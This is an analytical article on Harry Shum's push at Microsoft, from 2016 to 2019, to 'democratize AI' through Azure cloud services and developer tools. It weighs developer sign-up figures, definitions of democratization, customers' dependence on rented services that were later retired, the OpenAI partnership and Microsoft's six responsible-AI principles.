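# Harry Shum's case for "democratizing AI" through Microsoft's cloud services and tools

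## What Harry Shum proposed and what Microsoft offered

Harry Shum is a computer scientist who ran artificial intelligence (AI) and research at Microsoft from September 2016 to late 2019. While in that job, he argued that every developer and organization should be able to build with AI, and that Microsoft would supply the means. Microsoft called this "democratizing AI", a phrase that refers mainly to widening access to AI and has little to do with voting on it or sharing control of it. The means were mostly cloud services, which are computing power and software that run on a provider's machines and that customers rent over the internet. Most of what Shum offered to outside developers ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

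Shum's field is computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images. According to Microsoft's profile page *Harry Shum*, he earned a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University and joined Microsoft Research in 1996. In 1998 he moved to Beijing as a founding member of the laboratory now called Microsoft Research Asia, which he later directed. From 2007 to 2013 he was responsible for developing the Bing search engine. He later took charge of both research and commercial product work at the same time.

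### The record from 2016 to 2019

On September 29, 2016, Microsoft merged its research laboratories with the teams behind Bing, the digital assistant Cortana and several other products to form the AI and Research Group, led by Shum, with more than 5,000 computer scientists and engineers. In the press release (Microsoft, 2016), the chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of "democratizing access to intelligence", and Shum linked "democratizing AI" to the tools, software, services and cloud computing that Microsoft sold.

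In a post that Microsoft (2016) published under his name the same day, Shum described the approach as an effort to "democratize AI and to make it accessible and valuable to everyone". He explained the merger by writing that progress in AI would not come from isolated research labs alone, because it also needed the experience of running products at very large scale. He closed by crediting Nadella with the aim of giving tools to every person and organization. Shum was the most persistent voice for the idea in the AI group, but it was company policy from the start.

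On November 15, 2016, Shum wrote in Microsoft's *Advancing our ambition to democratize artificial intelligence* that everyone deserves to be able to take advantage of recent breakthroughs, at work and at home. He also announced a partnership with OpenAI, then a nonprofit research organization. At a small gathering in San Francisco that December, according to Microsoft's account, he called himself a "researcher-turned-product guy" and said the company would democratize AI by putting it into products such as Office 365 and by creating a platform on which others could build.

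At Build 2017, its annual conference for developers, Microsoft repeated the message without the slogan. In a post published on May 10, Microsoft (2017) promised to make AI available to everyone "from developers and data scientists to tech enthusiasts and students". One of the post's headings was "Bringing AI to every developer", but the word "democratize" does not appear anywhere in the text. Some copies of the post are unsigned, but Microsoft's index of Shum's blog posts confirms that he wrote it. The index lists seven posts between February 2016 and November 2019, and all but one date from July 2017 or earlier.

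On January 17, 2018, Microsoft released *The Future Computed*, a book about AI and society. Shum and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and chief legal officer, wrote the foreword together, and their teams wrote the contents (Smith and Shum, 2018). Nothing in the foreword can therefore be treated as Shum's view alone, and the chapters are even less direct evidence of what he thought.

Shum's last post for Microsoft, *Bringing autonomous systems to engineers* (November 6, 2019), extended the idea to engineers who design machines and industrial processes and may know little about AI. He proposed two methods. In machine teaching, an expert breaks a hard control problem into easier lessons and sets the goals and safety limits, and the learning algorithm trains on those lessons instead of starting from nothing. In simulation, the algorithm makes its mistakes in a software model of the machine,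 where a failed sensor or a crash does no damage. Microsoft was working with MathWorks, a maker of engineering software, to bring such simulators to Azure. Shum again did not use the word "democratize", but as in 2016, he proposed giving people with a problem and no AI training a tool that hides the difficult part.

A week later, on November 13, Microsoft announced that Shum would leave and chief technology officer Kevin Scott would take over his duties, as Northwest Asian Weekly's *Microsoft's Harry Shum is leaving* (2019) reported. GeekWire gave his leaving date as February 1, 2020, while Microsoft's profile page lists March 1.

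Shum has since returned to the question of access several times, but none of the reports has him using the Microsoft slogan, and the cloud is no longer the obvious route. In Shanghai in February 2025 he praised the Chinese company DeepSeek for releasing its model openly, because more people could then build on it, according to Zhang (2025), in *Open-Source Models' Market Share Will Surpass that of Closed Source Models*. As council chairman of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, he approved HK$250 million for 500 graphics processors so that more students and faculty could take part in a campus program on AI for science, according to HKUST (2026). By late 2026 he sounded more worried. On November 24 he told a Shenzhen audience that he had been struck by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy's estimate that about a billion people have used large AI models and perhaps 5,000 can reach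 the most advanced ones, according to 智东西's *欢迎黄仁勋归来！沈向洋近3小时硬核演讲，灵巧手是人类在AI面前最后的尊严* (2026). Shum doubted that he was among the 5,000. Eight days later in Hong Kong he spoke about governance, saying that the question had moved from what AI can do to what it should do, as 谢 (2026) reported in *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*.

### Four parts, two of them for builders

At the launch in 2016, Microsoft divided its plan into agents, applications, services and infrastructure. Agents were assistants such as Cortana, intended to change how people interact with computers. Applications meant putting AI in every program the company made, from the photo app on a phone to Skype and Office 365. Under services, Microsoft would open the abilities it had built for its own programs, such as vision and speech, to "every application developer in the world". Infrastructure meant building what the company called the world's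 most powerful AI supercomputer in Azure and letting anyone use it.

The plan used one word for all four, but they do quite different things for an outsider. Microsoft's unsigned, undated page *Democratizing AI* gave SwiftKey as an example of an AI application. SwiftKey, a phone keyboard that ran on 300 million devices, uses a neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) to guess the next word. Someone who types on it gets some benefit from AI but can't make anything with it. Cortana is nearly the same. Microsoft let outside companies add functions to Cortana and put it into their own devices, but this mostly gave them a way to reach Cortana's users.

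Only services and infrastructure gave other people something to build with. Shum's "two ways" from December 2016 make the same distinction, between AI in products and a platform. The distinction matters when reading the company's numbers. More than 145 million people used Cortana by the end of 2016, which is evidence of wide distribution but not that a small firm in, say, Nairobi could now build an AI product.

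### How the tools worked

On the platform side, Microsoft offered several kinds of tools, which differed mainly in how much of the work it had already done for developers.

Cognitive Services required the least work from developers. It offered ready-made AI functions for vision, speech, language, knowledge and search through an application programming interface (API), a defined way for one program to send requests to another and get answers back. A developer signed up and received a key, a string of characters that identified the account. The developer's program then sent the key and some data, such as a photograph or a sentence, to Microsoft's servers, where a model that Microsoft had already trained processed the data and returned an answer in a form the program could read. Shum said at Build that this took "just a few lines of code", and the published samples roughly support this.

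Video Indexer, one of the services new in 2017, could analyze a video in several ways from one request. A news agency, for example, could upload a video and have its program check at intervals whether processing had finished. The service then returned a transcript, identified the different speakers as separate voices, listed the faces and on-screen text it had found, and rated sentiment as positive, neutral or negative. The agency would have needed specialists in speech, vision and language to build all this itself, but one programmer could set up the service in about an afternoon.

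Ready-made functions fail when a customer's categories are unusual. A general image service may recognize a shoe but not identify which of a shop's 200 shoes it is. For such cases Microsoft sold services that supplied the learning method and let customers train it with their own examples or feedback. At Build, Microsoft's Cognitive Services team added three of them. Custom Vision learns to recognize whatever pictures the customer labels. Bing Custom Search limits a web search to the parts of the web the customer picks, and needs no code. Custom Decision Service chooses what to show a visitor. A news site, for example, can use it to rank the articles on its front page and send it data on readers' clicks, which it uses to adjust the ranking.

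The Bot Framework was a toolkit for building chatbots and connecting them to messaging channels. In November 2016 Microsoft added the Azure Bot Service, which also ran the finished bot. According to Microsoft's launch announcement, a developer could start from a template, such as a bot that fills in a form by asking questions, and edit the code in a web browser. The developer could then switch on channels such as Slack, Skype, Facebook Messenger or text messages, so that one bot could answer in all of them. Microsoft maintained the servers, added capacity when more people wrote to the bot, and charged only for the computing the bot used. The developer could add Cognitive Services to interpret what people typed. The developer still had to decide what the bot was for and what it replied, and Microsoft acknowledged in the announcement that conversation is "pretty difficult to do well".

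A developer who wanted to train a neural network from scratch could use the Cognitive Toolkit, earlier called CNTK. Unlike the other offerings, it was open-source software, which anyone could download, read and change. A university group could run it on its own computers and keep the resulting model without paying Microsoft. But it took much more work, because the group had to collect the data, choose the network's design and work out why training had failed. Azure also supported rival toolkits such as Google's TensorFlow.

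Microsoft's infrastructure supplied the hardware for this kind of training. Neural networks learn through enormous numbers of simple calculations, many of which can run at the same time on graphics processors. These processors were expensive to buy and wasteful to leave idle. Azure's N-Series machines, on general sale from December 2016, let customers rent them. Shum named early users including Esri, which makes mapping software, and Jellyfish Pictures, a visual effects studio that used the processors to render images, not for AI. In May 2017 Microsoft began a limited trial of Azure Batch AI Training, a service for training networks on Azure with whichever framework the developer preferred. In practice, the "AI supercomputer" for anyone consisted of these services, which were useful to customers who could pay for them and knew how to train a network.

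### One case worked through

Custom Vision is the clearest example of what Shum had in mind, because it gave people a trained neural network even if they didn't know what one was. Microsoft's sample program trained the service to tell hemlock trees from Japanese cherry trees. The steps below follow that sample, using an invented plant nursery that wants its app to identify a tree from a customer's photo. All the numbers are also invented.

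The nursery creates a project and two tags (Microsoft's word for labels), "Hemlock" and "Japanese Cherry". It uploads 50 photos of each tree with the right tag attached and starts the training. Microsoft's servers adjust a neural network until it separates the two sets of photos reasonably well, while the nursery's program checks now and then whether training has finished. The nursery then marks the trained version of the model, which Microsoft called an "iteration", as the one to use. From then on the app can send a new photo and a key to a web address and receive a probability for each tag, such as 93% for Japanese Cherry and 4% for Hemlock.

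The service does nothing further, so the nursery has to decide whether 93% is high enough for an automatic answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs it $10 in returns and annoyance, and having an employee look at the photo costs $1. If the probability of the top label is *p*, answering automatically has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × $10, which is less than $1 when *p* is above 0.9. The nursery therefore sets its threshold at 90%. The cherry at 93% gets an automatic answer, and a blurry photo at 71% goes to an employee. If mistakes cost more, as they would with poisonous plants, the threshold should be higher.

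This sum assumes that about nine in ten of the photos marked 90% are labelled correctly, which isn't guaranteed for photos unlike those used in training. If the nursery took all its pictures in spring, when the cherries were in blossom, the model may have learned to identify them by little more than the colour pink. A customer may also send a photo of a maple, and a model trained on only two kinds of tree can still give it a confident but wrong label. A sensible precaution is to hold back some labelled photos from training, preferably ones that customers took, and count the model's errors on them before launch. Microsoft's sample sends a single test image, which shows that the connection works but gives almost no information about accuracy.

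The nursery controls the photos and tags, when to retrain, which version to use, the threshold, and what the app does with an answer. Microsoft controls the design of the network and the training method. In the May 2017 setup, Microsoft also ran the finished model on its own servers and issued the key needed to access it, so the nursery could use the model without holding a copy. Microsoft also decided the price, the terms of use and whether the service would continue. Custom Vision was then a free preview, which gave little assurance about any of these. A nursery that had trained its own network with the Cognitive Toolkit would not have depended on Microsoft for any of this, but it would have needed to employ someone who could do the training.

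### How many developers came

Microsoft published several counts of developers, with a different verb nearly every time.

| Date | Product | Developers | Microsoft's wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | Bot Framework | 40,000 | "have used it" | Microsoft, unsigned page |
| November 2016 | Bot Framework | more than 50,000 | "already building bots" | Microsoft, Shum's post |
| December 2016 | Bot Framework and Cognitive Services together | more than 67,000 | "now using" | Microsoft, event account |
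| May 2017 | Bot Framework | more than 130,000 | "have registered" | Microsoft, Shum's post |
| May 2017 | Cognitive Services | more than 568,000 | "have signed up" | Microsoft, Shum's post |

The number of Cognitive Services rose from 25 in December 2016 to 29 in May 2017. Shum reported sign-ups for the tools from more than 60 countries.

Its growth rate is harder to determine. In December 2016 the two products together had a little over 67,000 developers. Five months later Cognitive Services alone had 568,000, more than eight times as many. Real growth could explain the increase, but a change in the counting method seems more likely to me. The smaller figure, for developers "now using" the products, may cover only people active at the time, while the larger, for those who "have signed up", may include every account since the launch in 2015. But Microsoft defined neither, and on the day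 Shum wrote that 568,000 developers had signed up, the Cognitive Services team wrote that the same 568,000 "are using" the product.

The difference matters because signing up takes almost no effort. A student who opened a free account during the conference, labelled one picture and never came back counts as much as a company whose business runs on the service. Judging active use would require the number of accounts that sent requests in a given month, and how many were still doing so a year later. Judging whether access had spread would also require knowing who the developers were, since it would have spread much less if the 568,000 worked at firms that already had AI teams than if they worked at firms that had none. Microsoft provided neither kind of data in these announcements.

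Microsoft did name some customers. Uber used the face recognition service as a safety check for passengers, a Japanese bank was developing a receptionist bot, and Amicus used Bing Custom Search in an app it was building to help global aid donors find projects. These cases give better evidence than the totals do that outsiders could build something real with the tools. But Microsoft chose the examples, and Uber, at least, could have hired its own researchers.

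## What "democratizing AI" meant and the argument for it

Sign-ups measure only one of the things that "democratizing AI" can mean. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found four meanings in the way AI companies use the phrase. Democratizing use means more people can use AI products. Democratizing development means more people can help design and build them. Democratizing profits means the money AI earns reaches people outside the companies that own it. Democratizing governance means the people AI affects have some influence over who may build, use and share it.

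Microsoft's offerings from 2016 to 2019 fall almost entirely under use and development.

| Meaning | Microsoft's offerings | What an outsider gained |
|---|---|---|
| Wider use | Cortana, SwiftKey, AI features in Office 365 and Skype | A more capable product |
| Wider development | Cognitive Services, Custom Vision, Bot Framework, Cognitive Toolkit, rented graphics processors on Azure | Parts, tools or hardware to build with |
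| Wider sharing of benefits | None directly | Whatever customers could earn from their own products |
| Wider say in governance | None | No vote on prices, terms or which services continue |

Seger and colleagues themselves cite Microsoft's promise to put intelligence into every application as an example of wider use of AI and a later Microsoft tool for training models without code as an example of wider development. The other entries come from applying their definitions to the products.

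Cognitive Services are a borderline case. A developer who sends photos to Microsoft's face recognition service builds an app but doesn't help build the recognizer and can't alter it. Custom Vision and the Cognitive Toolkit fit the definition better. The 568,000 people who signed up for Cognitive Services could therefore build with AI, but probably only some of them were building AI itself.

Microsoft's clearest statement about distributing AI's benefits came after Shum had left, when his successor, Kevin Scott, said in 2021 that it would be "a failure" if most of the value from AI went to a handful of companies on the US West Coast. Seger and colleagues list ways to prevent that, including taxes and a "Windfall Clause", under which a company binds itself to give away part of its profits if they ever exceed, say, 1% of the world's economic output. Shum offered nothing similar; his customers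 could earn money with the tools, and Microsoft kept what it charged them.

Seger and colleagues give governance priority over the other three meanings, because people who had a real say might choose to restrict access to some systems. On this view, wide access is good only when the people it affects would want it. They suggest "broad accessibility" for anyone who just means "available to everyone", which would have described Microsoft's program accurately.

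Microsoft used the term loosely, as was common. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that, among research papers on language technology and machine learning that take up the theme, 59% do not state how democratization is supposed to happen and 75% do not state what it is for. Microsoft was more definite than most, since it named the people it wanted to reach and the products it would use to reach them.

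### The dispute over a wider say

Some researchers think democratizing AI means more than widening access to it. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argue that democratizing AI effectively requires democratic governance, above all for decisions that affect whole societies. They cite early attempts such as Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which the companies sought the public's views on how AI should behave, and propose a scale for judging how far such efforts go.

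In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) opposes this kind of program and makes five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that legitimacy does not require it, that it duplicates existing institutions, and that it uses so many resources that it creates injustices. He adds that the public has its own moral blind spots, and that participation is the wrong sort of remedy for the injustices that prompted the call for it. He would prefer to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. For example, if a bank's loan software treated some applicants unfairly, the better remedy on this view would be a banking regulator properly accountable to the public rather than a citizens' panel for every bank.

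The objection about resources is serious, since people with free time and strong opinions are the most likely to take part. Seger and colleagues concede that relying on volunteers gives a process only a weak claim to legitimacy, and suggest choosing participants by lot, as for a jury. The objection about duplication is less convincing when a company makes the decision alone, because ordinarily no public body decides whether a cloud service will exist next year. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken, while accepting that democratization may have real drawbacks.

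Despite his paper's title, Himmelreich criticizes public participation in governance, which Microsoft wasn't offering. Someone could accept all five of his objections and still want every developer to have access to Custom Vision.

### The argument in the 2018 foreword

The fullest statement of why access matters that carries Shum's name is the foreword he wrote with Brad Smith. The argument of Smith and Shum comes down to four premises:

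1. AI "will be useful wherever intelligence is useful".
2. Individuals and organizations can build their own AI products from ready-made parts such as computer vision and speech.
3. They will do so, because organizations wrote their own applications for the personal computer (PC) once they had the means.
4. This is "far preferable to having only a few companies control the future of AI".

The conclusion is that Microsoft should make the parts available to everyone. Smith and Shum did not set the argument out in this form. The remark about usefulness comes from a passage about which companies and countries will prosper, and the rest comes from a single paragraph on why responsibility for AI should be shared. Microsoft connected the two in the unsigned first chapter, arguing that AI brings such large benefits that everyone must have the chance to use it.

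In 2018 the premise about usefulness was largely a forecast. Microsoft admitted in the same chapter that most progress so far had come in narrow tasks, such as recognizing an image or predicting traffic, and that AI was nowhere near a child's understanding of the world. The forecast has held up, and language models are now used for work in so many fields that few critics of Microsoft's program would dispute the premise.

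The premise about ready-made parts also had some support at the time. Microsoft described an assistant called Roxy that helped officers who process benefit claims at Australia's Department of Human Services. It drew on the department's policies and three months of officers' questions to their managers. In early use it answered nearly 80% of the questions it received, and Microsoft expected it to cut the officers' workload by about 20%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because some of the answers may have been wrong, the reduction in workload was only a prediction, and a national government department has more money and staff than most organizations.

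Ready-made parts have since become easier to use. Microsoft's current service for interpreting typed requests uses a large language model, so it can start work without training examples. The premise therefore holds for a great many organizations. But it was too strong for "every individual and organization", as Smith and Shum put it, because someone still has to choose a suitable problem, test the result and decide how many errors are tolerable.

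### Owning a computer and renting a service

The argument depends more on the comparison with the PC than on its other premises. In the first chapter, Microsoft recalled that when Bill Gates and Paul Allen founded the company, computing was mostly confined to large central mainframes, and they wanted to bring it to everyone. Microsoft said it was now "aiming to do much the same with AI".

The comparison to the PC is accurate as a prediction that outsiders would build things. People wrote programs for the PC that its makers had never planned, and customers did something similar with Microsoft's AI services. Scott later gave the general reason, which is that people at technology companies "can't possibly imagine" everything of value that others could do with AI.

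The comparison between cloud AI and the PC doesn't hold for ownership. Someone who bought a PC and a spreadsheet program in 1985 could use both until the machine broke, even if the makers raised their prices or dropped the products. A cloud customer can use a service only while the provider accepts their key. In this respect Azure is more like the mainframe, which many people shared and somebody else ran.

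Microsoft has since raised prices, replaced some services and shut others down. Web search was one of the original function groups in Cognitive Services. Starting in October 2020, Microsoft moved its Bing Search APIs out of its AI services and promised to support customers already using them through those services for up to three years. On May 1, 2023, it raised the price of web search on one common plan from $7 to $25 per 1,000 requests, according to ITPro's *Microsoft hikes Bing Search API prices to "reflect technology investments"* (2023). For an app that made 100,000 searches a month, the monthly bill would have risen from $700 to $2,500.

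Two years later, on May 12, 2025, Microsoft announced that it would shut down the Bing Search APIs on August 11, which gave developers about 90 days, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft ends Bing Search APIs on August 11*. Microsoft's recommended replacement cost considerably more and fed search results to an AI agent instead of supplying raw data. Larger customers such as the search engine DuckDuckGo would reportedly keep their access, according to *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* (2025). If so, the shutdown fell on the small developers Shum had wanted to reach.

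Microsoft retired LUIS (Language Understanding Intelligent Service) more slowly. Developers used it to work out what people wanted from what they typed, so that a bot would treat "get me a table for two" as a restaurant booking. Microsoft announced its retirement in 2022 and stopped accepting new projects that October. It later moved the final date from September 30, 2025, to March 31, 2026, after customers asked for more time, according to a post on a Microsoft blog, *Announcing the Extension of Some Language Understanding Intelligence Service (LUIS) Functionality* (PeytonFraser, 2025). Every request to LUIS has failed since the final date, as Microsoft confirms in its documentation.

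Customers could export their project as a file containing the example sentences and labels they had written. Microsoft told them to adjust the file's format, import it into the newer service, and train and test a new model. Microsoft kept the old trained model, so customers had to check the new one's accuracy from the beginning. Still, Microsoft handled the retirement fairly considerately, giving more than three years' notice and a clear route to a successor.

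Microsoft has stopped maintaining the Bot Framework software development kit (SDK), the library of code from which developers built their bots. Microsoft's *What is the Bot Framework SDK?* gives December 31, 2025, as the end of support and directs developers to newer products for building AI agents. In the last release note for the Python version, *Bot Framework Python SDK 4.17.1*, Microsoft promised that existing users "will not be disrupted". That is true of the code, which developers can keep, but a bot that relied on LUIS to interpret messages could still run on April 1, 2026, without being able to understand them.

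The Cognitive Toolkit is the exception, because users ran it on their own machines. Microsoft (2019) announced on March 29, while Shum was still in his post, that version 2.7 would be the last main release. It closed the project to changes on February 17, 2026, according to the code's public page, Microsoft's *CNTK*. Anyone can still read and copy the code, and users can convert their models to ONNX, an open format that lets other software run them. A university group that trained a network with the toolkit in 2017 still has that network. The PC analogy works here, and good evidence supports the reply that open tools reduce dependence.

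Renting can still cost less than building, even if the provider raises its prices and retires services. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinic pays $3,000 a year for a rented language service and would spend $60,000 a year to build and run its own. If the rent rises in the same proportion as the price of Bing's web search did, it comes to about $10,700 a year. If the provider also retires the service every five years, and moving to a new one costs $15,000 each time, that adds an average of $3,000 a year. The clinic then pays about $13,700 a year, less than a quarter of the cost of running its own service.

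So the risk that a provider will raise prices or retire services doesn't defeat the case for access. For most small organizations, renting AI with some disruption is better than having none at all. The tradeoff is different for a company whose whole product depends on the rented function. A small search engine built on Bing might not survive a change made with 90 days' notice, however cheap the service had been.

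### Whether many builders prevent control by a few

Broad access to the building blocks can coexist with control by a few companies, though Smith and Shum present such access as the alternative. Hundreds of thousands of developers can build on a service while one company sets its price and decides when to shut it down. The PC is an awkward precedent for their argument. Outsiders wrote a great many applications for it, yet in 2001 a US appeals court upheld a finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained a monopoly in PC operating systems.

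How widely control of AI can be shared probably depends on the size of the system. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) objects that "democratization" in this context means broad access for businesses, and that control of large AI systems can hardly be democratized at all because designing and producing them takes too much expertise, organization and energy. Small, specialized systems might be different. A plant nursery could own outright a model that tells hemlocks from cherry trees, but it could hardly own a large language model.

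Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI shows how the difference grew. In the November 2016 announcement, OpenAI chose Azure as its main cloud, and Microsoft called making AI accessible to everyone "an ambition we share with OpenAI". In *OpenAI and Microsoft*, Brockman, Sutskever and Altman (2016) welcomed a partner that believed in "democratizing access to AI" and promised to publish their research and release open-source software. They also expected to use thousands to tens of thousands of Azure's machines within months. Very few customers could rent that many, although the same kind of hardware was available to anyone.

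Microsoft and OpenAI had shared the ambition of making AI available to everyone, but Microsoft later obtained exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products, which its rivals could not use in the same way. In 2026, revised terms freed Microsoft to compete directly with OpenAI using its own models, according to Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. By late July, Microsoft had also given up its exclusive access, according to Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*.

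Microsoft's financial ties to OpenAI remain very large. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). In a single quarter reported that October, it received $10 billion from OpenAI, nearly 11% of its total revenue, and OpenAI planned to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, according to *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (24matins, 2026). An analysis of company filings attributed about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI, according to *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026).

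These figures include a share of OpenAI's own revenue as well as payments for computing, and they cover only one cloud company, so they do not measure control of AI as a whole. They are also consistent with a huge increase in use, because OpenAI sells what it builds to the public and to other developers. But access to finished models had spread much further than the ability to make them. In 2016 Microsoft had described an AI supercomputer that anyone could use, and ten years later a single laboratory was by far the most important customer for its AI business.

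The best reply to the objection about control, which Smith and Shum did not make, is that companies now publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The user keeps a copy, as the buyer of a PC did, and no provider can switch it off or raise its price. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, advertised that it ran on ordinary consumer graphics processors. Outsiders have occasionally made large models too. Seger and colleagues describe BLOOM, a language model covering 46 languages that more than 1,000 volunteers developed over a year, with coordination from the company Hugging Face and money from the French government.

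BLOOM shows that large models can come from groups other than powerful companies, though its volunteers needed state funding. Most users of open-weight models are in a weaker position than those volunteers. They can run and adapt the version they have, but they depend on its maker for the next one, and many would have to rent hardware to run the largest models. It is still reasonable to want AI built by many rather than controlled by a few, as Smith and Shum did. But rented services did little to bring that about, and Microsoft stopped developing the offering that came closest, the Cognitive Toolkit, in 2019.

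## How wide access fitted Shum's views on responsible AI

In their 2018 foreword, Smith and Shum wrote that giving more people the opportunity to build AI would also spread "the shared responsibility needed to address AI issues and their implications". A company that trains a model and uses it only in its own product is solely responsible when the product goes wrong. If a small lender rents the model and builds the product, at least two organizations contribute to the result.

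They also wrote that the people who create AI know best how it works but may not know what role it should have in society. They therefore wanted governments, universities, businesses and civil society to help decide that role.

In the book's unsigned second chapter, Microsoft divided responsibility for AI among its makers, the organizations that use it and governments, which the foreword had not done. It said makers should check their training data, test their systems in bad conditions as well as typical ones, and give customers the information they need to spot faults. Organizations that use AI for serious decisions should involve people who know the field, train staff to interpret the results, and keep a person accountable. Governments should fund research, open public data to developers and start using AI themselves, partly to learn from the experience. In a post launching the book, Smith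 and Shum listed governments with developers and businesses as future builders of AI, so the bodies that would one day write the rules were also prospective customers.

Sharing responsibility can add duties but still leave some losses uncompensated. Microsoft wanted courts to apply negligence law to injuries from AI, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a clinic rents an image service and both the clinic and the provider take reasonable care, but an error that neither could reasonably have foreseen injures a patient. Under negligence law, the patient bears the loss. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays even if it was careful. Microsoft argued that negligence law rewards good conduct and leaves room for innovation. This position is defensible, but it also suits Microsoft's interests as a supplier to hundreds of thousands of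 developers.

### The six principles in a loan decision

Smith and Shum proposed that AI systems should be fair, reliable and safe, private and secure, inclusive, transparent, and accountable. In the second chapter, Microsoft explained that fairness means treating people in similar situations alike. Reliable systems work as intended even in unexpected conditions or under attack. Private and secure systems use personal data lawfully and protect it from theft. Inclusive systems serve a broad range of people, including those with disabilities. Transparency lets people understand how a system reached a decision about them, and accountability means the people who design and deploy a system answer for how it operates.

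Microsoft illustrated fairness with a model that gives a loan applicant a 70% chance of default. If the model is accurate, 70 of every 100 applicants with that score will default and 30 will repay. Microsoft warned that a loan officer who takes the score to mean "bad credit risk" and rejects all 100 may treat the 30 who would have repaid unfairly.

The example is slightly odd, because a lender who understood the score perfectly would probably reject these applicants too. If each loan is $1,000 and defaulters repay nothing, the lender loses $70,000, and the 30 good customers would each have to pay more than $2,300 in interest to cover it. The officer can help them only by finding out something that wasn't in the model's data, such as a new job, and Microsoft can't do that from its servers.

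The table applies the six principles to an invented lender that trains such a model on Azure with its own loan records.

| Principle | What Microsoft can do | What the lender has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Supply tools that compare errors between groups | Look for past discrimination in its records and choose when to refuse a loan |
| Reliability and safety | Keep the service running and test the training software | Test the model on recent applicants and retrain it when the economy changes |
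| Privacy and security | Protect the stored data from theft | Collect only data it may lawfully use, and limit which staff see it |
| Inclusiveness | Make its tools usable by developers with disabilities | Offer a form that a blind applicant can complete |
| Transparency | Publish how the method works and where it fails | Tell applicants why it refused them |
| Accountability | Answer for faults in the service | Answer for the decision |

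Microsoft can't fully meet any of the six principles alone. It comes closest on security, because it runs the servers, although a careless lender could still expose its key. Fairness depends heavily on the lender. Microsoft has more control over a ready-made service such as speech transcription, because it chooses the training data and the customer can't inspect the model.

Reliability can also depend on knowledge that only the customer has. Microsoft described a research system for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The system learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia, which was true, but only because doctors treated them faster and more thoroughly. So it might have recommended against admitting them. A doctor would probably notice the mistake quickly, while an engineer at a cloud company might not.

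### Shum's position from 2017 to 2019

In a post that Microsoft published in July 2017, before the book came out, Shum wrote that "we can't – and don't want to – put the brakes on" AI's progress, but that the company wanted to advance responsibly. He wrote that people who used its tools should be able to understand how the tools worked and what data they relied on, and that the tools should be "as inclusive and unbiased as possible", but he did not propose any test that a product had to pass. He referred to AI principles that Nadella had announced the year before, and wrote that responsible progress needed a community larger than one company.

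In a January 2018 interview for Axios' *Microsoft tries to write the book on AI*, Shum and Smith were asked how fair the algorithms then used for loans, jobs and parole were. Shum replied that existing algorithms contained a lot of bias from the data, the models and the training, and that he didn't think anyone had the solution yet. He said Microsoft would ideally have "shipping criteria", tests that every AI system must pass before release, as it already had for accessibility, "but we're not there yet."

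This candid answer is hard to reconcile with selling AI to everyone. More than half a million developers had already signed up for Cognitive Services, and Microsoft kept selling it without waiting for the tests to be ready. In Microsoft's defence, most customers were probably doing harmless things like sorting photos, and a company learns about faults partly from use. That is reason enough to sell a service that identifies trees, but a much weaker reason to sell one for the loan and parole decisions Axios had asked about.

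The comparison with accessibility also makes fairness look easier to test than it is. A tester can check whether screen-reading software can read a button aloud, and the result will hold for most customers. But a model's fairness depends on the people it is applied to and how the customer uses its output, so a system could pass Microsoft's test and still treat one lender's applicants unfairly.

At a conference in San Francisco on March 25, 2019, Shum promised that Microsoft would "one day very soon" add an AI ethics review to the privacy, security and accessibility audits it required before releasing a product, MIT Technology Review reported. He said the industry needed to "engineer responsibility into the very fabric of the technology", and admitted that self-regulation would not be enough. He also wanted to educate consumers about the sources of the content they saw, since AI was making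 fake audio and video easier to produce.

In answer to an audience question, Shum said, "We absolutely will offer our technology to the U.S. government and the military," according to SiliconANGLE's *AI's big challenge* (2019). A group of employees had recently petitioned Microsoft to end a contract to supply the military with augmented reality equipment, and Nadella had refused. At least in public, Shum's idea of responsibility was mainly about how Microsoft built its products and much less about turning customers away.

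### Principles first, laws later

Smith and Shum thought AI would need laws as well as principles. They expected some people to use AI to cause harm, as criminals had used the post for mail fraud and the telegraph for wire fraud, and they wrote that dealing with this would take "a new generation of laws". But they wanted the technology to mature first, then people to agree on principles and developers to work out good practices for meeting them. Governments would then be in a better position to legislate. They thought this would take more than a couple of years but almost certainly less than two decades.

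This order is defensible because lawmakers can easily regulate the wrong thing when a technology is changing fast. A detailed law written in 2018 around image recognition might have been of little use for chatbots.

However, nothing in this sequence delays sales. Microsoft had offered Cognitive Services since 2015, so customers were using them before the company published its six principles and long before any new law. Smith and Shum replied that "doing nothing now and waiting for two decades" would also be a mistake, and that society had to strike a balance. Microsoft added that existing laws on privacy, credit and employment already applied to AI. This is a good answer to people who wanted no AI laws, but it doesn't address the narrower proposal that Microsoft could have sold the low-risk services first and held back the riskiest until it had tests for them.

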